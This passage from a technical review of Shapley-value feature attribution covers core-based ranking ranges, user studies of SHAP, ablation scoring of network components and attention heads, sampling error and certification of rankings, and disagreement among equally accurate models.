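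Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, make the redefined scores practical by checking sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. A set of features counts as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the explained input on those features has the same prediction. Using the same samples for both methods, they compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's for several types of model on ten tabular data sets and a collection of handwritten digits. The comparison gave the most weight to the top three features. The rankings were essentially uncorrelated, whether SHAP's scores were ordered by signed or absolute value.

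This shows that the two methods measure different things, but not which one a user needs. Sampling also reintroduces a problem that Sundararajan and Najmi found with the conditional method. If no other sampled input shares a feature's exact value, that feature counts as sufficient by itself, so the scores depend on how coarsely the analyst rounds continuous values.

### Rankings that hold in every stable division

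Another way to test a ranking is to check whether it holds when the interactions are divided differently. Game theorists call a division of the total stable if every coalition receives at least its own worth, and the set of stable divisions is called the core. In the loan game, B and C together must receive at least 4.5 and A at least 1. The total is 5.5, so A gets exactly 1. B can then get anything from 0 to 2.5, and C gets the rest of the 4.5.

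In *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*, Delbianco and Tohmé (2026) propose reporting this range for every feature. They prove that if all interactions are between pairs and none is negative, a feature's range runs from its worth alone to the loss from removing it, with the Shapley value at the midpoint. The loan model's ranges follow this rule. C ranks above A in every stable division, because C gets at least 2. Stable divisions can differ on the order of A and B, and of B and C, because a division may favor B for no reason. Any division that treats equal partners equally would still rank C above B.

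The ranges also distinguish the three models with identical Shapley values. In the additive model, A + 1.25B + 3.25C, only one division is stable. In the model with a negative interaction, A + 4.25B + 6.25C − 6·B·C, no division is stable because the features are worth 1, 4.25 and 6.25 alone, a total of 11.5, but only 5.5 together.

When the core is empty, analysts can use the nucleolus, the division that minimizes the largest shortfall of any coalition, then the next largest, and so on. Delbianco and Tohmé prove that it equals the Shapley value whenever features interact only in pairs, so it can give a different ranking only in games with interactions among three or more features.

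In one example, a model predicts the logarithm of the price of 807 mobile phones from seven characteristics. A coalition's worth is the variance of the predictions when only its features vary, and a division of the total variance is stable if every coalition gets at least its worth. Customer ratings get 47 per cent of the variance and storage gets 30 per cent, but their stable ranges are 30 to 63 per cent and 16 to 44 per cent, so a stable division can put storage first. The main camera's stable range is 4.5 to 8.9 per cent, but mean absolute SHAP scores, rescaled to add up to 1, give it 12.6 per cent. They also give ratings, storage and battery together 5 percentage points less than the variance these three account for by themselves, so a reader who adds up the three scores will underestimate their joint contribution.

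The other model forecasts the size of retail orders from 15 features. Delbianco and Tohmé computed the worth of all 32,768 coalitions of features and found that the core is empty. However the total is divided among the features, some coalition receives less than its worth, by at least 61 per cent of the total variance.

| Feature | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost | 0.322 | 0.434 |
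| Store | 0.155 | 0.201 |
| Time from procurement to order | 0.135 | 0.128 |
| Unit price | 0.093 | 0.169 |
| Margin | −0.011 | −0.197 |

The profit margin is nearly irrelevant by its Shapley value but ranks third by absolute score in the nucleolus. Any two of cost, price and margin determine the third, so the model can get the same information from any pair. When Delbianco and Tohmé reset features to their averages in order of absolute score, the forecasts changed by 0.412 on average with the nucleolus and 0.380 with the Shapley value, against 0.325 for a random order. The advantage is small, and the model had no skill in forecasting new orders.

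### What people do with the rankings

Kumar and colleagues review several studies of how people use such explanations. In one, many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. In another, managers at a company judged a model useful solely because some of its top-ranked features matched their intuition. A third found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

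In the experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, explanations made reviewers more confident but no more accurate. The researchers compared eight versions of the method that differed in how they filled in absent features. Five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and many of the others already knew machine learning well. Participants reviewed cases from five data sets on maternal health, credit, home equity loans, income and card fraud. Except in a control condition, they saw a chart of the four features with the largest absolute Shapley scores, but didn't know which version they were seeing. They decided whether each case was a risk, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

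The odds of a correct decision were between 0.76 and 1.19 times those without an explanation, with standard errors of about 0.2, so any version could have modestly helped or harmed accuracy. Accuracy depended far more on whether the model's own score was right. Confidence rose most with the conditional version, where the odds of reporting a higher level were 1.58 times those of the control. The ratio was 1.55 for a version that compared each case with one that actually led to a different prediction, and 1.49 for one that used the average input as its reference. Filling in values uniformly at random had almost no effect on confidence (1.02).

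Participants found the explanations clearest when the software drew a value for each absent feature separately from the data, which ignores all the relationships between features. They found a reference input of all zeros the most confusing. Confidence was lower with charts that concentrated the score on a few features, although designers often assume such charts are easier to read.

The participants saw the order of the features, the lengths of the bars and a few sentences derived from the scores together, so we can't tell from the study which of these made them more confident. To isolate the effect of the ranking, an experiment would have to show different people the same features in different orders.

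## What a ranking of model components says

Researchers also use Shapley values to find out which parts of a network contribute most to its performance. The players are then parts of the network, such as neurons (single units), filters (their counterparts in networks that process images) or whole layers. In a language model, they are often attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones. They can also be features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. The worth of a coalition is a measure of how well the model performs when only the coalition's parts are working, such as its accuracy, its loss (the error that training reduces) or the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer.

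We can picture the loan model as a network that adds up the outputs of three components, which compute A, 2C and 2.5·B·C. If switching a component off means replacing its output with 0, the components score 1, 2 and 2.5. These scores add up to 5.5, like the features' scores of 1, 1.25 and 3.25. But a single component now computes the interaction between B and C, so the interaction's 2.5 is no longer split between two scores.

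### Ways of switching a part off

A component always has to output something, so the analyst must choose what replaces its normal output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines several choices. Zero ablation replaces the component's output (its activation) with zeros. Mean ablation uses its average activation over many inputs. Resample ablation uses its activation on another input drawn at random. Counterfactual ablation, which researchers often call activation patching, uses its activation on a matched input that calls for a different answer.

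Suppose the loan network has a fourth component that adds 3 to everyone's log-odds. Suppose also that half of all applicants have each feature, independently of the other features, and that the matched applicant has A and C but not B. The network only adds its components' outputs, so each component's score is its output for our applicant minus the output that replaces it.

| Component | Zero | Mean | Matched applicant |
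|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.5·B·C | 2.5 | 1.875 | 2.5 |
| Total | 8.5 | 3.375 | 2.5 |

The constant component ranks first when we replace outputs with zeros and scores zero under the other two methods. A component is a null player, and so scores zero, if its output is zero when we replace with zeros, if its output on this input equals its average when we replace with means, and if its output is the same for both applicants when we replace with the matched applicant. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that many researchers prefer means or resampling because both delete only the information that varies across the inputs. An analyst can then isolate one language task and ignore, for example, general grammar processing.

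In real networks, later components use the outputs of earlier ones. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that zeroing an irrelevant component can therefore push later, relevant components into states that rarely occur. The choice of replacement matters most when much of the network is replaced. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), zeros, means and resampling agreed to within seven percentage points when researchers removed the components that a prediction depended on. When they kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases with zeros and 3 per cent with resampling. Zeros did better partly because they also removed components that had been suppressing the answer.

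A Shapley value averages over coalitions of every size, so it depends on what a component contributes both when almost all the others are absent and when almost all are present. The top of a ranking can still be stable. *Beyond Importance* (2026) measured the sensitivity of GPT-2 small to 24 groups of components in a test of factual recall. The same group ranked first whether the researchers replaced activations with zeros, means or activations from another input, although the size of the effects depended on the method.

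### Neuron Shapley

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) made it practical to compute Shapley scores for the components of large networks. Its main example was Inception-v3, an image classifier, with the 17,216 filters as the players. The worth of a coalition was the network's accuracy, without retraining, when every filter outside the coalition was fixed at its mean output.

Their algorithm starts from the intact network, switches the filters off one at a time in a random order, and records how far accuracy falls at each step. The average fall in accuracy from removing a filter, taken over many orders, estimates its Shapley value. Once accuracy drops below a threshold, the algorithm counts the remaining filters in that order as contributing nothing. It also continues sampling only for filters whose confidence interval still contains the 100th-highest score, so it can stop once it has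 identified the top 100.

Each shortcut cuts the computation by close to a factor of ten. The saving from skipping networks whose accuracy has already collapsed suggests that the collapse usually came after the algorithm had switched off about a tenth of the filters. If so, nearly all of a filter's score comes from coalitions that contain more than nine-tenths of the filters, although the Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same weight.

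Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley scores cut accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Removing the top 30 reduced accuracy to chance, which took about twice as many filters when they were ranked by neuron conductance, a gradient method. Ghorbani and Zou also scored filters by the network's ability to recognize a single class. For carousels, removing the top ten filters left 20 per cent accuracy with Shapley scores and 64 per cent with conductance. On the four classes they reported, Shapley scores also identified critical filters more effectively than ranking filters by how much performance drops when each is removed alone.

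Ghorbani and Zou describe the scores as dividing up the accuracy of the full network. Strictly, the scores divide up that accuracy minus the accuracy with every filter off. The subtraction hardly matters for the network that sorts images into 1,000 classes, where guessing is right about 0.1 per cent of the time. It does matter for their other network, which classifies faces by gender and still gets 40 or 60 per cent right when it gives every face the same answer.

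For that network, Ghorbani and Zou also defined worth as accuracy on a set of faces balanced by gender and race, and switched off the filters with the most negative scores. Accuracy on Black women's faces rose from 54.7 to 81.9 per cent, and average accuracy rose from 84.9 to 91.7 per cent. Removing 105 filters chosen by conductance raised average accuracy only to 88.7 per cent. Ghorbani and Zou needed to test the removal because a negative Shapley score doesn't guarantee that removing the part will help. The score is an average that includes coalitions far from the intact network.

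### Experts and attention heads in language models

The language model Mixtral 8x7B has 32 layers, each with eight sub-networks called experts, and sends each token to two experts per layer. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, scored all 256 experts on nine tasks: addition, subtraction, multiplication, recognizing five languages and naming capital cities. For arithmetic, a set of experts' worth depended on how closely the digits of the model's answer matched the correct ones. The calculation used 1,000 random orders of the experts and took nearly nine days on one graphics processor.

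One expert in the second layer had a high score on every task. Removing it lowered accuracy by 16 per cent, from an average of 87.8 per cent, while removing the other seven experts in that layer changed little. Dixit and colleagues then tested the arithmetic ranking on a set of school mathematics problems, of which the intact model solved about 65 per cent. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14 per cent, about as much as removing a single high-ranked one. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. The ranking is clearly informative, but comparing its top with its bottom doesn't show that it is better than a ranking that takes less computation.

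Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, scored the 144 attention heads in each of two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. For each of 67 English constructions, they measured the worth of a set of heads by the model's accuracy at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair. They removed heads in random order and stopped once fewer than half remained, so their scores measure what a head adds to a network that is at least half intact. They warn that a head's importance is hard to separate from the damage done by replacing it with zeros.

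Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, compared two methods for choosing which attention heads to keep in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They zeroed heads and defined a coalition's worth as the model's accuracy on history questions. One method used the LASSO to fit a linear model with one coefficient per head. If every coalition is equally likely to be sampled, the coefficients of the best linear fit are the heads' Banzhaf values, which the LASSO shrinks toward zero. The other method also estimated interactions between heads, and it found better sets of heads to keep at all three pruning levels and in all three ranges of layers tested. Interactions within a layer were stronger in deeper layers, so a list with one number per head leaves out more there.

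An attention head also has parts: it compares a query from one position with keys from others to determine how much to attend to each, then copies the corresponding values. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) treats the query, key and value channels as players, each carrying information from either the original prompt or a contrasting one. Three players form only eight coalitions, so the method can compute the scores exactly, and they add up to the head's total importance. This property, called efficiency, is useful here because the method needs weights that divide a known total.

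Other Shapley scores for heads come from different games. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) trains a separate classifier that uses measurements of the heads to predict whether the language model's answer is right, then computes SHAP values for that classifier. A high score means that a head is a good indicator of correct answers, but the head may do nothing to produce them.

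Learned features are harder to score with Shapley values because a dictionary can contain many thousands of them, and every coalition requires another run of the model. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranks heads, neurons and sparse-autoencoder features by learning which of them to keep, and compares the result with gradient methods. It doesn't average over all coalitions, so its scores can't be interpreted as utilities the way Shapley values can.

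### Two heads that do the same job

Suppose either of two heads alone produces an effect of 1, and both together also produce 1. Each head has a Shapley value of 0.5, but when both are present, removing either one does not change the output. Adding or removing a single head never changes the output by 0.5.

A third head that always adds 0.4 makes the consequences for pruning visible.

| Head | Adds alone | Lost if removed | Shapley value |
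|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second copy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third head | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If we remove one head, it should be a copy, but the Shapley ranking puts the third head last, so we would remove that one first. If we remove two, the Shapley ranking correctly leaves one copy, with an effect of 1, while the ranking by single removals leaves only the third head, with an effect of 0.4. Measuring the single removals again after each step solves this case. Once one copy is gone, removing the other would reduce the effect by 1, so we remove the third head next.

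Sometimes no ranking of heads gives the best pruned network at every size. If two heads have an effect of 1 together but none separately, and a third has an effect of 0.6 alone, the best pair leaves out the best single head. Any fixed order then gives the wrong choice for either one head or two.

Identical heads split the credit equally, so each scores lower when there are more copies. Ten identical heads that together contribute 1 would score 0.1 each and rank below a head that contributes 0.2. Approximations can make this worse. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) prunes heads using a shortened Shapley formula, which adds a head's own worth to half the sum of its pairwise interactions and ignores larger groups. It defines worth as an entropy that measures how varied the heads' attention patterns are. If a group's worth is its joint entropy, two identical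 heads with entropy H have an interaction of −H, and each correctly gets H/2. With three identical heads, each gets H − ½·2H = 0, although its exact Shapley value is H/3. The method would then rank all three below any head with a positive score.

Prompts can also contain copies. An instruction that appears twice may matter a great deal even though deleting either copy alone changes nothing. Naudot and colleagues propose a method that takes less computation by calculating Shapley values within a window of neighboring segments, which slides along the prompt while the text outside it is always kept. A window of one segment gives the single-removal scores, and a window as long as the prompt gives the exact Shapley values. If the two copies are too far apart to fit in one window, the method always keeps one while testing the other, so both score zero. Moving them close enough to fit in one window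 would give them positive scores, even if the model's answers stayed the same.

In the utility reading, 0.5 is a reasonable value for a copy's role. If the other copy works with probability p, having this one is worth 1 − p, which averages 0.5 when every p is equally likely. Ben, who dislikes relying on partners, values the role at 0.7, since the interaction here is −1 and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. When an engineer removes one head from a network in which the other is known to work, p is 1 and the loss is zero, so neither 0.5 nor 0.7 is a correct prediction of that loss.

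### Backup heads in GPT-2

Real language models contain heads like these. A standard test gives GPT-2 small a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Three heads, called the primary name movers, help the model write "Mary". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing all three lowers the logit difference between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the primary and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

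Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring each head's effect in the intact model and again without the primaries, then ranking heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking puts a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.941, compared with 0.603 for a ranking by single removals and 0.665 for the best gradient method that uses only the intact model. The growth in a head's effect is the sum of all its interactions with the removed heads. A Shapley value averages the small effect and the large one, so it gives a backup some credit but doesn't show that the credit depends on the primaries' absence. The ranking method requires knowing the primaries beforehand. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the probability fell to about 0.40.

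Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, found that patching ranks the backups above the primaries, with effects of 0.74 and 0.14. They compare this to a puzzle about causes in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown, so her throw seems to make no difference. They instead patch sets of heads and hold some later heads at their values from the original run, so that those heads can't take over. The primaries then rank above the backups, with effects of 1.16 and 0.60.

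When Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, the Shapley value gives each of them 0.5, because either throw alone would break the bottle and a coalition's worth doesn't depend on whose rock arrived first. For the same reason, a Shapley ranking can't distinguish a primary head from a perfect backup. Holding the backup at its original value creates a different game, in which removing the primary lowers the worth by 1 and removing the backup changes nothing.

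One of the sampling methods in *Slaying the Hydra* is closely related to the Shapley value. It takes the average effect of patching sets of k heads that include a given head, subtracts the average effect of sets of k heads that don't, and averages over different sizes k. If it counts every size from 1 to n − 1 equally and holds no heads fixed, the result is

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{n}{n-1}\,\bigl(\phi_i-\bar\phi\bigr),$$

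where φ̄ is the mean Shapley value of the n heads. The Shapley formula uses the same averages but compares sets that differ by one member. Summing over all sizes leaves a difference that is the same for every head. In the loan game, A, B and C get −1.25, −0.875 and 2.125. C's lead over B is still eight times B's lead over A, but A now has a negative score although it always adds 1. This is a positive affine transformation that keeps the order and moves the zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that a head with no causal role may not score zero, and they use only the order.

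### How much cheaper rankings miss

These examples show that removing one component at a time can mislead, but not how often it does. *Slaying the Hydra* tests several rankings on three language models and five tasks. One of its scores is the share of the effect that disappears when researchers patch the top-ranked heads, averaged over sets of up to about 25 heads with extra weight on small sets. A method that learns from sets of heads scored 0.65 on average with one configuration per model, and patching one head at a time scored 0.64. Ignoring the signs of the effects made a larger difference. Ranking the same single-head effects by absolute size lowered the score to 0.56, because heads that work against the right answer then rank near the top.

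The best ranking also depends on whether we remove the top heads or keep only them. *Matryoshka attribution* learns which heads to keep. It had the highest worst-case score for how well the kept heads preserve the model's performance, but scored only 0.55 for the damage from removing them.

Patching every head takes many runs, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates each effect by multiplying the change in a head's activation by the gradient. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-70B and found a correlation of 0.983 between the effects but a rank correlation of only 0.60. The two methods' top 20 heads overlapped by 95 per cent and their top 150 by 91 per cent. This can happen when a few heads have large effects and most have almost none, because tiny errors then change the order at the bottom of the list. A head's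 place in the top 20 is therefore more reliable than the order of two heads further down.

Individual heads near the top can still be badly misplaced. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes a head in GPT-2 that ranks 7th by actual patching but 27th by the gradient estimate, which understates its effect by a factor of 4.4. Neither study compares gradients with Shapley values, but they show how much a ranking can change even before accounting for interactions.

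### Comparing across layers, tasks and models

Scores for parts in different layers are comparable if all the parts are players in one game, as Mixtral's 256 experts were, but not if each layer is a separate game. Suppose two heads in different layers produce an effect of 1 together and no effect otherwise. Each head scores 0.5 in a joint game, but 1 if we score each layer separately and leave the rest of the network intact. Butler and colleagues analyzed three ranges of layers as three games, so we can't use their results to rank a head in the first range against a head in the last.

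Shapley scores divide up a model's performance, and that performance differs between tasks. Mixtral scored about 90 per cent on addition and 55 per cent on multiplication, so the same number of points is a larger share of its performance on multiplication. Dixit and colleagues avoid this problem by correlating the experts' scores on one task with their scores on another, because a correlation doesn't change if we rescale or shift all the scores for one task. In the first six layers, the experts' scores were highly correlated across all nine tasks. In later layers, they were highly correlated only within arithmetic or within language recognition. Ghorbani and Zou likewise found a rank correlation of 0.3 between how much filters matter for accuracy and how much they help an attacker fool the network.

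A component's job in one model is weak evidence of what the component in the same position does in another. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) measured the effects of all 1,024 heads in a dense and a 75 per cent sparse version of a model, and compared the top ten heads for each of nine tasks. The average overlap (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two lists) was 0.00585. This corresponds to one shared head across all nine tasks, about the 0.9 expected from random lists. These were effects of single heads, but comparing Shapley scores by head position has the same problem if the heads have changed jobs.

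The size of a score also depends on how much redundancy training has produced. Ghorbani and Zou retrained their gender classifier with dropout, which randomly switches filters off and so makes them more likely to duplicate one another's functions. The retrained network had similar accuracy (95 per cent compared with 98), but its scores clustered closer to zero and removing its best filters reduced its performance less. A filter with a low score in the retrained network may do the same job as one with a high score in the original.

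Fekete and Bjerva compared BERT and RoBERTa without assuming that each head in one model has a counterpart in the other. Within each model, they grouped the 67 constructions by how similar their head scores were, then checked whether the two models produced the same groups. Six of the ten groups largely corresponded, including one for words such as "ever" that need a negative context. They also switched off the ten highest-scoring heads for a construction in BERT. For three of those six groups, this hurt performance on other constructions in the group significantly more than on constructions outside it.

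## When a difference between two scores is larger than the error

The loan scores are exact because three features form only eight coalitions. Thirty features form more than a billion, so for most models the software estimates the scores from a sample of coalitions. Two estimated scores can differ just because of which coalitions the software drew, and a second run may reverse their order.

### Estimating scores from random orderings

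The simplest method follows the definition of the Shapley value. The software draws a random order of the players, adds them one at a time to an empty group, and records how much the worth changes each time. It repeats this for many orders and averages each player's changes. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, point out that most worths are used twice, as the end of one player's contribution and the start of the next player's, so an order of n players needs only n + 1 worths.

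In the loan model, A always adds 1, so its estimate is exact after one sampled order. B adds 2.5 in the half of all orders where C joins before it, and nothing in the other half. Its contributions therefore have a standard deviation of 1.25, and the standard error of its estimate after m sampled orders is 1.25/√m. B's true lead over A is 0.25, so estimates from a small sample often rank A above B.

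| Orders | Standard error of B | B below A | Tied | B above A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 17% | 21% | 62% |
| 50 | 0.18 | 6% | 4% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.13 | 2% | 1% | 97% |

We can tell B from A at the 95 per cent level if the estimated lead is at least 1.96 standard errors. With a true lead of 0.25 and a standard error of 1.25/√m, the true lead reaches that threshold at m ≈ 96 orders. Even then the test detects the difference only about half the time, because the estimated lead is as likely to fall below 0.25 as above it. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time takes about 196 orders. The number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the lead, so a lead half as large would need four times as many.

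### Getting more out of each worth

B's error disappears if the software follows each order with its reverse. In the order A, B, C, A adds 1, B adds 0 and C adds 4.5. In the order C, B, A, A adds 1, B adds 2.5 and C adds 2. The averages are 1, 1.25 and 3.25, which are the exact scores. C joins before B in exactly one of the two orders, so each of them gets half of their interaction. This doesn't work for an interaction among three features, because with one order and its reverse, only two of the three get a share of it.

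*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why such pairing helps by proving that the scores depend only on the difference between each coalition's worth and the worth of its complement, all the other players. In the loan model, A is worth 3.5 less than B and C together, B is worth 3 less than A and C, and C is worth 1 more than A and B. The additive model A + 1.25B + 3.25C has the same three differences, so it has the same scores.

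Most analysts use a regression method called KernelSHAP. It looks for the additive model that best fits the worths, under the condition that it must match the worth of no players and the worth of all players exactly. Among n players, the squared error for a coalition of s players has the weight

$$w_s=\frac{1}{s\,(n-s)\binom{n}{s}},$$

where the last factor is the number of coalitions of that size. The coefficients of the best fit are the Shapley values. For the loan model, the best fit is the additive model above. With many features, the software fits the regression to a sample of coalitions. Fumagalli and colleagues also cite a proof that this gives exact scores when the software pairs every coalition with its complement and no interaction involves more than two features.

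One study compared 11 estimators on eight games with 14 to 101 players, allowing about 100 worths per player. LeverageSHAP, a refined version of the regression method, had a mean squared error 3 to 16 times smaller than that of random orderings. The study's new method, which fits only the part of the worths that affects the scores, had a smaller error than LeverageSHAP on every game. On the game with 101 players, the errors were 2.7 for random orderings, 0.75 for LeverageSHAP and 0.13 for the new method.

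Hiraki and colleagues use a fixed set of 2n + 2 worths for n features, with no random draws. Their rule averages what a feature adds alone and what the model loses without it, then adjusts the total. The result equals the Shapley value when features interact only in pairs, but it can be wrong when larger groups interact. With twenty features, the rule needs 42 worths instead of 1,048,576.

For a ranking, the error in the difference between two scores matters more than the error in each. When the software uses the same orders for B and C, an order that raises one feature's score lowers the other's. C's lead over B is 4.5 in some orders and −0.5 in others, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Kolpaczki and colleagues instead draw a coalition and measure what each feature adds to it, or what the coalition loses without the feature if it is already a member. C's lead is then 2 in two-thirds of the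 draws, and the standard deviation falls to 1.44. We could also compare a coalition's worth when C joins with its worth when B joins instead, and the difference is exactly 2 every time. None of these methods helps to rank A and B, whose order depends on whether C is present.

### Exact scores for products and trees

For some models the software can avoid sampling. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) computes scores for games in which a coalition's worth is a product with one factor per player, or a weighted sum of such products. Suppose each other player is independently present with probability t. The average of each product is then the product of the average factors, so the software doesn't need to list coalitions. Averaging over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, as it did for Ann when she had no idea how reliable the bank's data connections were.

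With n players, the quantity to be averaged is a polynomial in t, and evaluating it at about n/2 well-chosen values of t gives the exact average. Mohammadi and colleagues scored 396,065 features in a survival model in about five minutes per explanation, or 0.36 seconds with a tolerance of one millionth. Decision trees also fit this form. An input reaches a leaf only if it passes every test on the way there, so a tree is a sum over leaves of products of yes-or-no factors. TreeSHAP, an older algorithm, also computes exact scores for trees, and its running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of features.

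### Errors that more orderings do not reduce

An exact calculation removes the error from sampling coalitions, but not the error from using a finite reference data set in place of the whole population, which Mohammadi and colleagues state their guarantee excludes. B outranks C when half the reference applicants have only a clean record and the other half have none of the three features, but C overtakes B when the share with a clean record falls below 4/9. If the bank draws 100 reference applicants from a large population split evenly between these two groups, C ranks above B in about 14 per cent of draws, even if the bank then computes the scores exactly. With 1,000 reference applicants, C almost never ranks above B.

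The worths may also be approximations. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) uses a trained approximation of the worth function to score pieces of a language model's context. If every worth is off by at most ε, every score is off by at most 2ε, and drawing more orders does not reduce this error. The difference between two scores is also off by at most 2ε, because it is an average of differences between two worths. B would therefore keep its lead over A even if every worth were off by up to 0.125.

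Retraining can change the scores even if every calculation is exact. Suppose again that the applicants who pay into a pension (D) are exactly those with a steady job (A). A model that uses D in place of A makes the same prediction for every applicant in the bank's data, so the random seed may decide which of the two the trained model uses. With the marginal method, the feature the model uses scores 0.5 and the other scores 0.

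Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of features in order. This is because a ranking that reflects each model must change when the model does. In a survey of 77 public data sets, they found unstable importance rankings in 68 per cent. These were rankings for whole models, such as mean absolute scores, and the percentage doesn't measure how many pairs of features in each data set were unstable.

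Caraker and colleagues suggest training at least five models and dividing the average gap between two features' scores by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96, the order is unreliable. They report that averaging the scores of 25 models reduces reversals to below 1 per cent. They also treat interchangeable features as tied, so in the pension example, A and D would both score about 0.25.

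Whether retraining counts as a source of error depends on the claim. If a rejected applicant wants to know why the bank's model rejected her, it doesn't matter which features another model would have used. But if someone concludes from the scores that steady jobs predict repayment better than pensions, the claim is about applicants, and retraining with a different random seed could have led to the opposite conclusion.

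### Certifying a ranking or a set of top features

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether an estimated ranking is correct, given sampling error. Their procedure compares the top feature with each of the others. If it passes, the procedure compares the second feature with those below it, and continues until a comparison fails. The features that passed are in the right order with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. A variant tests only whether the top group contains the right features, not their order. The tests allow for the possibility that a feature ranks above the others partly because sampling error raised its estimate.

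One study explained the predictions of neural networks on five data sets, using 30 inputs from each and 50 runs per input. The procedures' error rates never exceeded their guaranteed limits. On German credit data, the method typically certified only one rank, or two if users accepted a 20 per cent chance of error. At the 5 per cent level, it couldn't certify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

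If one keeps drawing orders until the test passes, the stated error rate no longer holds, because each new look at the data is another chance to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. SPRT-SHAP uses a stricter test that remains valid however often one looks. StableSHAP discards the samples for two features it can't separate and draws a new, larger set, whose size it estimates from the gap between the two scores and the spread of the samples. For A and B, this estimate is the 96 orders calculated above. StableSHAP certified the order of the top five features on all five data sets, while SPRT-SHAP often reached its limit without an answer.

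*SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) finds the features with the highest scores, an approach motivated by the notices lenders send to rejected applicants. The method computes a confidence interval for every score. It then compares the feature in the current top group whose interval reaches lowest with the feature outside the group whose interval reaches highest, and stops when these two intervals overlap by no more than a chosen tolerance. Until then, it draws new samples only for these two features where the estimation method allows it. On common credit data sets, this took about a fifth as many samples on average as narrowing every interval. The tolerance is necessary because no amount of sampling can separate two features with equal scores, but it means that a feature slightly below the true top group may be included.

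These tests assume that the estimates are roughly normally distributed. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) avoids that assumption by using Chebyshev's inequality. For independent estimates, the chance of ranking the two scores wrongly is at most the sum of the two variances divided by the squared gap. For A and B this is 25/m, so a 95 per cent guarantee takes 500 orders instead of 96. With 10 orders the bound is 2.5, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

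### Order relations on which accurate models agree

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, deal with retraining by keeping only the statements on which all sufficiently accurate models agree. They trained five neural networks on artificial data in which two features play identical roles. Four networks ranked the second feature above the first, and the average scores were 4.65 and 3.90. The fifth, which was the second most accurate, ranked them the other way round. Laberge and colleagues therefore leave these two features unordered, but they keep the statement that both rank above a third feature, because all five networks agreed on it. They drop a fourth feature, which has no effect in the data, because the networks disagreed about the sign of its score.

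For some types of model, researchers can check all the models whose error is below a threshold without training them one by one. One study of house prices allowed additive models an extra error of 200 dollars. Predictions for the cheapest house, which sold for 52,000 dollars, still ranged from 40,000 to 83,000 dollars. In all the models, overall quality mattered most for the third most expensive house. Three other features also mattered, but their order varied between models.

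The researchers also fitted models to the scores of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and used Integrated Gradients to compare a Black man of 22 with a white man of 54 who had a lower risk score despite a longer record. In the best-fitting model, race helped to explain the gap. Among all models with an error up to 2 per cent higher, some gave race the opposite sign, while age always had the largest effect. The scores the researchers had were therefore compatible with explanations that don't rely on race, but this doesn't show that COMPAS ignores race, because the models were stand-ins with only seven features.

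The result depends on the threshold, since allowing more models can only remove statements that all of them support. A strict threshold doesn't guarantee agreement, though. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares pairs of near-optimal models that predict the same class for the same input. Relaxing the accuracy requirement barely changed how much their explanations overlapped, particularly for images. In *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), similarly accurate models had to find the relevant object in a street scene. Agreement between their feature rankings, measured from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), was 0.32 for one type of model and 0.07 for another. A company could exploit this disagreement by reporting whichever accurate model has the most convenient explanation, a risk that *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) calls explanation hackability.

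### Intervals for tree models

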